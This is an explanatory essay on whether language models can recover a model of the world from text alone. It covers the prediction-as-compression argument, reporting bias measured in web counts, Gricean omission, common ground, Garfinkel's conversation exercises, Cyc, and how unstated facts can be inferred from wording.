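# Is the world implicit in language? The dispute over what text and private conversation leave out

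## What does it mean to say that the world is implicit in language?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. A model learns from a body of text called its training corpus, which for a large model contains trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and computer code. The model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. During training, it receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough rounds of this, even a text-only model, which learns without images, sound or action, can explain a tax form or name the rivers of France.

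One explanation is that regularities in the world produce regularities in what people write about it. People write about real rivers and real taxes, so a system that masters the writing also learns something about rivers and taxes. "Implicit-world hypothesis" is a convenient label for the idea that language, in sufficient quantity, encodes the reality its users live in, including much that no one states. If the hypothesis holds, a program could acquire a world model from text alone. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict or plan.

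People who argue about the idea often have different versions of it in mind. It comes in three strengths:

- Strong: enough text fixes nearly every feature of the world. A reader with unlimited computing power and nothing but the text could in principle work out the rest.
- Moderate: predicting text well requires modelling much of the world behind it.
- Weak: a learner can recover some non-linguistic structure from text.

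The Weak form is hardly disputed; the argument is over the Moderate and Strong forms. Even without a neural network, a table of how often each word in a large corpus occurs near each other word contains a rough picture of matters far outside grammar. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that simple linear operations on such counts reveal the difference between male and female terms or the relation of a country to its capital, and that the counts reflect aspects of the world "ranging from social structures to geography". They raise this as a warning to people who study networks, since a map found inside a network may already have been in the data. The same fact supports the Weak form, because that is a claim about language.

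### The argument from prediction

The best-known statement of the Moderate form comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. He made it in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. Sutskever said that to capture the statistical correlations in text really well, a model that predicts the next word has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text, even though it may look as if it learns only the correlations. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), quotes him as saying that "this text is actually a projection of the world." He listed people's hopes and motivations, their dealings with each other and their situations among the things a network learns in this way.

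The remark rests on an idea about compression. In training, the model's penalty for each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is one bit if p was a half and about ten bits if p was one in a thousand. The sum of these penalties over a whole text is the length to which a standard coding method could shrink the text using the model's predictions, so better prediction means better compression. Finding whatever makes the data regular improves compression. When the regularity comes from the world (ice melts, debts fall due, jealous people behave in certain ways), a program that represents the cause can leave out many separate facts about word order.

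Sutskever illustrates this with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers the suspects and says "the murderer's name is", and the model must predict the next word. Grammar narrows the choice to a name, and counting the names used earlier narrows it to the characters. Predicting the murderer more accurately than that requires having followed the clues.

The example also shows how uneven the incentive is. Suppose a novel has six equally plausible suspects. A model that knows only the cast has a loss of about 2.6 bits on the murderer's name, while one that has solved the case has a loss close to zero. That difference is the whole reward for solving the case, and it comes from one token in a book of more than a hundred thousand. Training encourages a model to learn facts about the world in proportion to how often they affect the next word and by how much, so it provides no incentive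 to learn facts that never affect the wording.

Two pieces of evidence accompanied the argument. The first was an earlier result from OpenAI, where researchers had trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found in it a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, though nobody had trained the network to detect this. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a simple world model of the reviewer's state of mind, though they mention later work that questioned its role in the network's predictions. The second was that text-only networks, Sutskever said, can learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because even visual information "slowly leaks in through text". A person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime, too few to rely on text for visual information, and so needs eyes, while a network that reads trillions of words can get more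 of it from text. He therefore described the relation between text and vision as an exchange rate, while granting that a network which also sees will learn things that text does not capture. This puts him in the Moderate camp, some way short of the Strong one.

He put the principle more sharply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the same year, saying that a model that is good at guessing the next token must have grasped "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He added that a good enough predictor could work out ordinary people's thoughts and feelings from their behaviour as recorded in text, and could even guess what a person with greater insight than any real one would do.

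A similar thought had appeared some months earlier in *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, which Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Its main subject is what sort of thing a language model is, if it is neither an agent with a goal nor an oracle that answers questions, but it also discusses how much a dataset can teach. Janus holds that a dataset can teach far more than its ablest author knows, because the limit is everything the texts together imply about what follows in the universe, given what else is the case. For example, one document may list the times of high water at a port and another the phases of the moon, and a predictor that has both can find a connection that neither writer knew of. Janus cautions that such knowledge may be hard to extract, and that the texts may contain too little information for some of the predictions that matter.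 Whether the Strong form holds depends on this second caution.

Sutskever has since changed his phrasing slightly. In November 2025, in Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*, he described training text as "like the whole world as projected by people onto text". The words "by people" are new, and they acknowledge that people decide what to write down. In the same interview he said that models generalise dramatically worse than humans do, and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of their data knows far less but knows it more deeply. The hypothesis is also harder to test on current systems, because the leading models of 2026 learn from images and from long practice at set tasks as well as from text, so their successes no longer show what text alone contributed.

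### A chain with two links

Much of the informal case reduces to a short argument. If X models Y, Y models Z, and each model is faithful enough, then X models Z. A language model is a very good model of text, and text is a model of the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. So a language model is a model of the world.

Defenders of the chain usually add a comparison with sight. If a program learned to predict video very well from nothing but patches of colour, people would say it had worked out that there are chairs and trees, and that chairs stay put when the camera moves. Few would call it a mere table of associations between patches. Defenders argue that words and patches of colour are equally meaningless to begin with, and that in both cases a learner has to infer the things from the pattern, so they see no reason to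 trust the inference for video and reject it for text.

One objection to the comparison is that people write about things only when they have a reason to mention them. Light travels from a chair to a camera by fixed optical laws, whether or not anyone finds the chair interesting. A written account of what happened in a kitchen may never mention the floor, which a video would show in every frame. Text also contains many details that no one could predict from the state of the world at large, such as which beer a writer drank the night before. The comparison still shows that a stream of symbols can be enough to reveal an underlying world, but whether text is such a stream depends on what writers include.

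This is the second link of the chain, and there is an exact way to see what happens when it gives. Li and colleagues separate three things that people tend to run together: the world, the process of observing it, and the data that result. In their notation the world is W, and a function α stands for observation, which in the case of text means everything by which events end up as words in a corpus. The network turns the text into an internal state by a function f₁. It contains a world model if some simple function g can read off from that internal state what a person would read off from the world directly, by a function φ. For every state w that the world might be in,

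φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Suppose that two states of the world, w and w′, differ in some respect, but people would have written exactly the same text in both, so that α(w) = α(w′). The right-hand side is then the same for w and w′, whatever g is. A larger network or longer training cannot recover the difference, because the text does not contain it. The Strong form amounts to the claim that such pairs are rare for nearly every feature one might care about.

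The result needs qualifying in real cases because models work with probabilities. A model that cannot tell w from w′ can still guess, and the guess will usually be right if the rest of the corpus makes one of them much more likely. For example, a model can infer that a novel's heroine has a liver even if the novel never mentions it. Such guesses supply the typical case, so they fail where the world is atypical and nobody wrote down the difference.

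Faithfulness varies by subject, so the chain's phrase "faithful enough" is misleading if it is read as a single grade for the whole of language. Suppose a corpus were right about ninety-nine facts in every hundred, with all its gaps in one area, such as how tools feel in the hand. Its high overall accuracy would not help someone who wanted to build a robot carpenter, and even a perfect copy of the corpus would have the same gaps. Kinds of text differ too. Timestamps, laboratory records, log files and tables of prices are close to plain measurement, while love letters are a looser guide to the events they describe. The chain therefore supports the Moderate form in areas where writers record the world closely, and supports very little in others.

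Two further gaps concern the language model itself. First, accuracy about text is different from accuracy about the world. A model that predicts its corpus well has to reproduce common mistakes where people make them, and dragons where they write fantasy. Learning to tell a fantasy novel from a ship's log improves its predictions, since the two continue differently, but training rewards the right next token whether or not the sentence is true. Second, good prediction does not by itself prove that a system has a model of the world. One could write a program, Li and colleagues note, that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Such a table would be impossible for ordinary language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, too many to list.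 But a system could still rely on many partial rules of thumb instead of a coherent model of the world, and only evidence from inside the system can show which it uses.

### The objectors

Some opponents of the hypothesis accept that the world could in principle be implicit in text, but reply that writers leave too much out. Their usual evidence is reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, hold that most of what people know about the physical world was never in words. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a position in between. In StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast transcript, he says that language contains more about the world than he had expected, and perhaps more than linguists had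 imagined. But he thinks that some things are largely missing from it, including spatial dynamics, the mechanics of moving things, and smell.

The most radical objection comes from the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026). He asks us to imagine clay tablets from a lost civilisation, in a script that nobody can read. Someone produces an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left, but we still don't know what the symbols mean. Barenholtz thinks language models have put us in the same situation with our own writing. In the model, he argues, "red" is a mark with a position relative to other marks, close to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", and it has no content beyond that position. Yet the model still produces coherent language. He concludes that language has an "autogenerative" capacity, meaning that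 it produces its own continuation from its own structure, without pointing to anything outside.

Barenholtz goes further in a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*. He says that language "doesn't need a world model", in people as well as in machines. In his account, perception gives language something to continue from. Seeing a friend come in works somewhat like a prompt typed into a chatbot, and language then runs by its own logic. He says that much of this remains mysterious to him.

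If Barenholtz is right, much less of the implicit-world hypothesis falls than the title of his essay suggests. He has a strong case that a model can produce language without any contact with the world while it does so. But the hypothesis concerns where the structure that the model uses came from. That structure can be enough for producing more language and still reflect the world that shaped it. "Red" sits close to "firetruck" and "blood" in English because fire engines and blood are often red, and people who had seen both wrote about them. If fire engines had always been green, "red" and "firetruck" would sit further apart.

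Even a sympathetic reading of Barenholtz leads back to this point. Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, want to combine his theory with the work of the linguist Roy Harris, for whom words have no fixed meanings and serve to coordinate what people do next in a particular situation. They hold that the structure a model learns belongs to the archive, the residue of past acts of communication, and is not language itself. They add that this structure cannot explain even an act as simple as saying boo to a goose. Even on this demanding view of language, one would expect an archive of what people said to one another while they cooked, traded and quarrelled to contain traces of cooking, trade and quarrels. On the same view, the archive lacks the situation that the speakers shared and had no need to describe.

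In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen give the sceptics a different answer. They draw on externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends only partly on what is in the speaker's head, and partly on the word's history and the community that uses it. They argue that even if a model's input consists entirely of strings, those strings have natural histories that tie them to things, and this may be enough for the model's own words to refer. If they are right, a model can use the name "Aristotle" to talk about Aristotle. This helps the hypothesis less than it seems to, because a person can refer to Aristotle and know next to nothing about him. The Moderate and Strong forms are about whether language supplies facts about things, and reference alone does not supply them.

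### How a fact can stand to a text

"Implicit" covers several relations, and the argument is easier to follow if we keep them separate. A fact can relate to a given body of text in any of four ways.

| The fact is | Example | What a learner has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | A sentence that asserts it |
| Presupposed | "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that the speaker has two legs. | A sentence that would be odd if the fact did not hold |
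| Traceable only in patterns of use | Two towns lie close together, and writers tend to mention them together, though none gives the distance. | Statistics over many sentences, none of which is enough alone |
| Absent | The colour of a mug that stood on a certain desk in 1987 and that nobody ever mentioned | Nothing about this mug, only what mugs are usually like |

The relation is between a fact and a particular collection of text, so it can differ from one collection to another. If the owner of the mug described it in a letter to her sister, its colour is stated in the letter and absent from the web. A fact can also stand in more than one relation to the same collection. That people have two legs is stated in anatomy textbooks, presupposed in complaints about sore legs, and traceable in the way people write about trousers. The hypothesis adds the second and third rows to the ordinary observation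 that books contain information. Its defenders say that these rows cover a very large number of facts and that a good predictor can recover them. Objectors who think that text leaves too much out point to the fourth row.

A fact can end up in the fourth row for three reasons. It may be so obvious that the people who know it best have the least reason to write it down. People may have said it in a kitchen or on the telephone, where no one kept a record that a model could learn from. Or it may never have been put into words, like the amount of pressure that loosens a stiff jar lid without cracking the glass. A larger or more intimate corpus would contain some of the unrecorded talk. More text of the usual kind helps much less with what is obvious, because new writers will leave it out too, so a learner must rely on presuppositions and patterns instead. For what was never put into words, any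 help has to come from descriptions of something nearby or from a source other than language.

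## Why do people leave obvious things unsaid, and how far does that distort text?

People leave out what is obvious because the person they are addressing usually knows it already. The philosopher Paul Grice gave this observation its standard form in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He treated conversation, even casual chat, as a joint effort in which each person expects the other to contribute what their common purpose requires at the moment. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) divided this expectation into several rules, which he called maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, but he added, "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." He compared this to helping someone mend a car. If that person needs four screws, he expects to be handed four, not two or six.

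Grice had doubts about the second half of the maxim, since saying too much might only waste time and his separate maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he also said it can do harm, because listeners may assume the extra information has some point. In the example that opens his discussion, somebody asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison is true but adds almost nothing to what the listener would have assumed, since nearly everyone who works in a bank has stayed out of prison. Because the speaker bothered to make it, though, it suggests that the friend is the sort to steal, or that his colleagues are crooks. A novelist who noted that her bank clerk had never been to prison, to help some future learner, would mislead her human readers in the same way.

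How Grice's maxim applies depends on the purpose and the audience. The sentence "cows have four legs" would be strange between two adults but is normal in a picture book. So Grice's account predicts that people omit a fact when they address someone who already knows it. It doesn't predict that nobody ever writes the fact down, so a corpus that includes picture books may contain facts that adults leave unsaid among themselves.

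### What speakers take for granted

To follow Grice's maxim, a speaker has to know what the other person needs to hear. Speakers are usually said to judge this from common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation know and know that they share. Stalnaker (2002), a philosopher who did much to develop the idea, describes it as the background information that participants presume they share, and traces the term to Grice's lectures. Under his stricter formal definition, which *What is common ground?* quotes, something is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end.

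The extra layers are there because it is not enough for two people to know the same thing. If Ann and Ben both know that the office is closed on Friday, but Ann doesn't realise that Ben knows, she will tell him. She will leave it out only if she thinks he knows, and Ben will understand a remark that depends on it only if he sees that she is relying on it. Nobody could check an endless series of such beliefs one at a time, and *What is common ground?* considers the definition fatally flawed. The first few layers are probably enough to explain why people omit things.

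According to the psychologist Herbert Clark, people infer what they share from simple evidence: they belong to the same community, they can both see the same things, or one of them has already mentioned the matter. He separates communal common ground, which people share as members of a group such as doctors or Londoners, from personal common ground, which comes from what they have done and said together. Personal common ground keeps growing because each new utterance updates it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This is one reason people who talk regularly can use shorter and shorter messages.

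Someone who writes for strangers can rely only on communal common ground. A newspaper will explain who the minister is, but not that the minister has a head. A couple talking at home can leave out both. Published text should therefore introduce particular people and events fairly well, but seldom state what every reader knows about people and events in general.

### Garfinkel's second column

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed how much two people can leave unsaid with an exercise described in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). His students wrote down an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet, and on the right side what they and their partners had understood they were talking about. One student reported telling his wife that their son Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store. He said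 no, to the shoe repair shop, and when she asked what for, he told her he had bought some new shoelaces. She replied that his loafers badly needed new heels.

Without the right-hand column, the wife's question about the record store seems unrelated to the parking meter. Dana had put a penny in a meter, so his father must have stopped the car while Dana was with him. She knew that her husband had stopped at the record store, either on the way to fetch Dana from nursery school or on the way back, and she wanted to know which. The couple spoke fewer than fifty words, but the student needed more than two hundred to write down what they had understood.

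An overhearer, who hears the whole conversation without taking part in it, could fill in some of the right-hand column. Anyone who knows what parking meters are for can work out that the car had stopped, and a language model could learn the same from other texts about parking. But reading about shoes would not reveal that the husband had broken a lace on one of his brown oxfords a few days earlier. In Clark's terms, the parking meter belongs to communal common ground and the broken lace to personal common ground, so obviousness to everyone explains only why the meter's purpose was left unsaid.

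Garfinkel's students filled in the left column quickly but found the right one much harder. He kept asking for more accuracy and clarity, and finally told them to assume that he would know what the couple had discussed only from a literal reading of what they wrote. They then "gave up with the complaint that the task was impossible." Each explanation introduced new terms and connections that needed explaining in turn, so the difficulty went beyond the amount of writing.

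In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a study of how people understand each other and machines, Lucy Suchman concluded from the students' failure that the contents of the right-hand column had never existed as a list in anyone's head. She argued that the students were producing them as they wrote, so the task had no end. She borrowed an example from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Someone who dashes out of an office doesn't consciously think that the floor continues on the other side of the door, but would say so if asked. For Suchman, the assumption comes into being when somebody asks the person to explain the action.

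If she is right, no corpus could ever contain everything that people take for granted, because there is no complete set of statements for it to contain. This is a strong objection to any version of the implicit-world hypothesis that expects enough text to describe the world completely, but a weaker one to the idea that a model can learn what people take for granted. The person at the office door has no complete set of statements either, and still answers correctly when someone asks about the floor. A model could do the same using what it had learned about buildings, even if it had never read that floors continue beyond doors.

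In another exercise, Garfinkel told students to ask acquaintances to clarify commonplace remarks, without letting on that this was unusual. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such encounters. When a woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, a member of her car pool asked what she meant, and she replied with open hostility that "A flat tire is a flat tire." When a husband said he was tired, his wife asked whether he meant physically, mentally or just bored, and whether it was his muscles or his bones. He soon told her to drop dead. These are anecdotes from students who were trying to annoy people, but they suggest that people enforce the habit of leaving things unsaid as well as follow it, and soon see anyone who insists on having the obvious spelled out as rude or ill.

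### Counting the distortion

Omission alone would do limited damage if it affected everything equally. Text would then mention each kind of event less often than it happens, but in the right proportions. One can express this with a simple relation. Let f(x) be how often something happens or holds in the world, and r(x) the average number of mentions that each case of it receives. The number of mentions in a corpus is then

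n(x) = f(x) × r(x).

A program that counts mentions can estimate how common things are from the counts alone if people are about equally likely to mention each thing when it occurs, but reporting bias means that this likelihood varies.

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) showed how much the distortion varies. They were writing for researchers who built programs to extract general knowledge from text and mostly assumed that claims made more often were more likely to be true. Their main evidence was a Google table of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. They compared it with the output of Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". Knext had produced 73 million distinct claims from novels, news, Wikipedia, blogs and other sources.

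Body parts make a good test because nearly everyone has all of them, so f hardly differs from one part to the next. Gordon and Van Durme counted how often the word for each part followed "his", "her", "my" or "your". They also counted words for common and uncommon actions. Some of their web counts follow.

| Body part | Mentions | Action | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 18,907,427 | Spoke | 11,577,917 |
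| Eye or eyes | 18,455,030 | Laughed | 3,904,519 |
| Brain | 3,277,326 | Murdered | 2,843,529 |
| Liver | 246,937 | Inhaled | 984,613 |
| Spleen | 47,216 | Breathed | 725,034 |
| Gallbladder | 17,419 | Exhaled | 168,985 |

Text mentions heads more than a thousand times as often as gallbladders. Some of the gap comes from idioms such as "lose your head" and "use your head", but idiom can hardly explain why livers come up fourteen times as often as gallbladders. Knext shows much the same pattern, with 934,721 extractions for eyes and 1,568 for the spleen. A program that used these counts to estimate how many people have each organ would wrongly infer that spleens are rare.

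The figures for actions are further from reality. "Murdered" appears about seventeen times as often as "exhaled". In 2006, some 6.5 billion people each breathed out around 20,000 times a day, and there were perhaps half a million murders that year, or roughly a hundred billion breaths for every murder. On that rough estimate, a murder gets more than a trillion times as many mentions as a breath. "Inhaled" appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled", though every breath in leads to a breath out. One likely reason is that people inhale smoke, fumes and dust, which are worth mentioning, and then breathe out as usual.

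The exact ratios depend on which words are counted and how. A writer can describe breathing without using any of the three verbs in the table. Knext produced fewer extractions about murder (16,890) than about breathing (41,215), partly because the program discards any claim about murder that doesn't include a victim. On the web, "was late" is about fifteen times as common as "was on time", though that count must include sentences about the hour, such as "it was late". But Knext, which extracts claims about people, found 31,168 cases of a person being late and 14 of a person being on time. Success can be as newsworthy as failure. The phrase "won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

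We can estimate r better for crashes, because Gordon and Van Durme had official figures on how often they occur. They compared web mentions of each kind of crash with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. Dividing one by the other gives the last column.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
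| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

A plane crash therefore gets roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The figures in the last column are informative only when compared between vehicles, because the crashes come from one country in one year, while the mentions come from web pages that may discuss a crash from any country or decade, or one in a film. Even this comparison is approximate. The figure of 83 looks too low to include private flying, which has well over a thousand accidents in a typical American year. Counting those would lower the ratio to about a thousand, which is still a large distortion.

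As a result, ranking the dangers by how often people mention them gives the wrong order. Motorcycles were the most dangerous of the three per mile travelled, with a crash every 122,000 miles, compared with every 388,000 miles for cars and about every 80 million for planes. Yet web writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

### Five hypotheses about what goes unreported

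Gordon and Van Durme attribute these patterns to two pressures on writers. One is Grice's maxim. The other is the wish to be interesting, which leads people to write about murder whether or not it is common. They regard this wish as more psychological and social than linguistic. They derived five hypotheses from these two pressures.

1. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of what they say. They mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, and leave out two legs and yellow. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it." People do say that a crashed car was a write-off, because it might not have been.
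2. The more people care about something, the more likely they are to report it, even when it is no surprise. Reports of a forest fire count the homes destroyed and seldom the chipmunks killed.
3. Unusual facts go unreported if they are trivial. A scratch on someone's left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it rarely matters enough to mention.
4. The bias differs by genre. The sports pages overreport matches, and a celebrity magazine overreports something else.
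5. Some basic knowledge, which people need in order to understand anything at all, never gets stated.

Hair colour shows two of these pressures at once. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times on the web and "red hair" 382,989 times. People mention brown hair, although it is ordinary, because they care what others look like. But only one or two people in a hundred have red hair, so people mention it far more often than you would expect from how common it is.

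The fourth hypothesis gives the implicit-world hypothesis some support. Although a corpus that mixes genres still lacks what none of them reports, it can fill some of the gaps in each, because genres leave out different things. A surgical textbook covers gallbladders at length, and a novelist may describe a slow breath out to mark a moment of relief.

The fifth hypothesis concerns knowledge that nobody needs to be told by the time they can read, and it is the most serious of the five for anyone who hopes to learn about the world from text. Gordon and Van Durme give examples from the physical world: an object can't be in two places at once, solid things tend to keep their shape and colour, and you can't grab something that is out of reach. Other examples concern people, who do things for reasons, such as to get food or avoid suffering. Others are built into the meanings of words. "Above" and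 "below" exclude each other, and walking involves moving one's legs. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people are either born with such knowledge or pick it up by handling things before they can talk.

In a corpus of trillions of words, it is too strong to say that people "never" state obvious facts. Philosophers often cite the impossibility of being in two places at once, and every lawyer who offers an alibi relies on it. Gordon and Van Durme put their own examples into print by listing them. They also give no counts for this hypothesis, and counting would be hard because the same fact can be worded in countless ways. A more defensible version is that people state such facts very rarely compared with how often they rely on them, so the number of statements doesn't show how certain or important the facts are. If so, a program that looks for explicit assertions and trusts the frequent ones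 will fail. Whether a program that learns from how people use words would also fail is a separate question.

Gordon and Van Durme acknowledged that fully measuring reporting bias would require the true frequencies of a wide range of things, which nobody has. They concluded that, at worst, the bias might set an upper bound on how much human knowledge anyone could learn from text.

### Writing it all down by hand

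One way to get people to state the obvious is to pay them, as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat did in Cyc, a project he started in Texas in 1984. His staff wrote everyday knowledge in a formal logical language, one statement at a time, so that a program could reason with it. They recorded, for example, that a person has one mother, that a dead person stays dead, and that a glass of water spills when it tips over. In 1995, Lenat reported that about a million such statements had taken 100 person-years to write. By 2017 there were around 25 million, and the work had taken more than a thousand person-years.

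Cyc found paying customers, including hospitals and government agencies, and people could check its chains of reasoning. But Lenat had also expected that once the system had enough hand-written common sense, it would read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. It had not reached that point when he died in 2023. By then, language models that learned from text alone could answer many everyday questions that Cyc's staff had never written rules for.

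Cyc also had its own reporting bias. According to Lenat, quoted by Gordon and Van Durme, the program at one stage "concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous", because its staff had thought to enter only famous people from earlier times. People can write down obvious facts only if they notice them first. Gordon and Van Durme point out that hand-built resources already cover simple facts, such as which organs people have, and that the harder problem is the large amount of subtler knowledge that people are less likely to think of listing. Suchman had made a related criticism of the whole approach in 1985. She wrote that researchers who listed background knowledge always produced a partial list, as though they could finish it given enough time and space, and that they had no firm rule for deciding what belonged on it.

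### Distorted counts and missing facts

The researchers who gathered the evidence on reporting bias also did much to develop an objection to it, which is that text can misrepresent how common something is without leaving it out. Spleens are badly underrepresented on the web, but it still contains 47,216 mentions of somebody's spleen. A learner that used the content of those sentences and ignored how many there are could easily learn that people have spleens.

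Counts can be corrected if one knows how they are distorted. Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011), in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, assumed that a writer who shares knowledge with readers will mention only the minimum they need. Gordon and Van Durme illustrate this line of work with citizenship. A writer who calls someone Canadian will seldom add that she was born in Canada, but will often say so if she was born in Egypt. Suppose that 80 of every 100 Canadians in the news were born in Canada, and that reporters mention a Canadian birthplace 5 per cent of the time and a foreign one 90 per cent of the time. The articles will then state 4 Canadian birthplaces and 18 foreign ones, and a simple count would suggest that most Canadians are immigrants. A program given both reporting rates could recover the 80 and the 20 by dividing each count by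 its rate, which in the notation used above means dividing n by r to obtain f. However, r has to come from another source, because it can't be worked out from the counts alone.

Sometimes people's wording reveals what they consider normal even when they don't state it. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions that do this. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them. Presupposition, as in the complaint about sore legs, works this way too. Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, used simple patterns of this kind to estimate how often people do ordinary things. From "I hadn't slept in days", a program can infer that people normally sleep at least once a day. Grice's maxim explains why people mention going without sleep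 when they don't usually report having slept last night.

Distorted frequencies are still useful because they show what people care about, and Gordon and Van Durme observe that this can guide reasoning. A program that learns that John is a person would do better to conclude that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells, even though the second conclusion is more certain.

Constructions that depend on an exception to a fact work best when the fact sometimes has exceptions. Glasses occasionally survive a fall and people sometimes go without sleep, so writers have reason to mention it. No one walks through walls in real life, so sentences reporting it appear in ghost stories, whose writers treat the event as astonishing. Outside fiction, the facts in Gordon and Van Durme's fifth hypothesis have few exceptions that would reveal them.

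## Can a fact nobody states be recovered from what people do write?

A writer's choice of words depends on what she takes for granted, so readers can infer some of what she leaves unstated. They do this all the time without noticing. How much a learner with unlimited text and computing time could infer depends on how many different worlds could have produced the same text and on what the learner assumes about the people who wrote it.

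### Clues in the wording

Presuppositions are the best-known traces of unstated facts. Unlike ordinary assertions, they survive when someone denies the sentence. "I forgot the money to buy groceries", an example from Gordon and Van Durme, presupposes that people use money to buy things, and so does "I didn't forget the money to buy groceries". A learner can therefore pick up the fact without knowing whether the speaker forgot the money, or whether the speaker is a character in a novel.

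A single presupposition seldom establishes a general fact, though. The complaint about sore legs implies only that one speaker has two. To conclude that people usually have two, a learner has to notice that writers across millions of pages use "both" with legs, eyes and parents but "all" with fingers, and that they mention "the other" leg after someone hurts one.

Sentences about unmet expectations, such as a dropped glass that didn't break, are easier to misread. A program that counted outcomes would count "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" as evidence that crashes are harmless, even though the word "but" implies that people who crash their cars often get hurt.

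Implicit denials, such as the remark about the tree without branches, have no such marker, and some support only weak conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme would conclude from "Molly handed me a blue pencil" only that pencils are probably not always blue, which doesn't establish what colour they usually are.

People also reveal ordinary facts when they specify which person or thing they mean. "The man I met yesterday" implies that people meet each other, which hardly anyone would bother to assert. Claims inferred from such phrases may be more typical of everyday life than explicit assertions, but they are still subject to reporting bias, since "plane that crashed" is more common than "plane that landed".

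A learner can misread all of these clues. The extraction program Knext learned from the idiom "when pigs fly" that pigs may fly, and from the film title *True Lies* that lies may be true. It also extracted 126 instances of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, and 327 of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun. Some of those 126 may come from sentences that denied the claim. A language model uses much more of the surrounding text than Knext did, so it should make fewer such mistakes. But even a learner that read every clue correctly would mostly find out what people consider normal, and would get only a rough idea of how common it is.

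### Green bananas

Suppose people write about 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 are green. Writers mention the colour of only 1 per cent of the yellow ones, because readers expect bananas to be yellow, but they mention the colour of 30 per cent of the green ones. They then describe 9 bananas as yellow and 30 as green, so green accounts for 77 per cent of the colour mentions, although only 10 per cent of the bananas are green.

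A reader who knows the two mention rates can divide by them, as with the Canadian birthplaces, and recover the 900 and the 100. A reader who doesn't know them has a problem, because a very different world would have produced the same text:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow bananas | 900 | 231 |
| Green bananas | 100 | 769 |
| Chance that a writer mentions yellow | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance that a writer mentions green | 30% | 3.9% |
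| Mentions of yellow | 9 | 9 |
| Mentions of green | 30 | 30 |
| Bananas with no colour given | 961 | 961 |

In World B, most bananas are green, and writers are as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is yellow as when it is green. More text of the same kind would not help a reader tell World B from World A, since ten times as many bananas would give 90 mentions of yellow and 300 of green in both. The reader needs to know how much likelier writers are to mention the colour of a green banana than that of a yellow one. In World A, they are 30 times likelier.

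Other text could supply that ratio, most directly through records that cover every case. If an importer's inspection sheets give the colour of every box of bananas, their mention rate is 100 per cent and a reader can count the colours. Comparing the sheets with novels and blogs would show how much those overreport green. Adding more genres is not enough by itself, because each brings its own unknown mention rates. The reader must know, or be able to safely assume, the rates for at least one genre, and must have reason to think that the genres all describe the same sort of bananas.

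Related phrases help too. People call a paint "banana yellow", and they say that a banana is "still green", which implies that it will change. These phrases would be odd in World B. The two worlds in the table produce identical text only because people in the example do nothing with bananas except mention their colour. Real language offers many more ways to tell the worlds apart. The next section covers measurements of whether models get such colours right.

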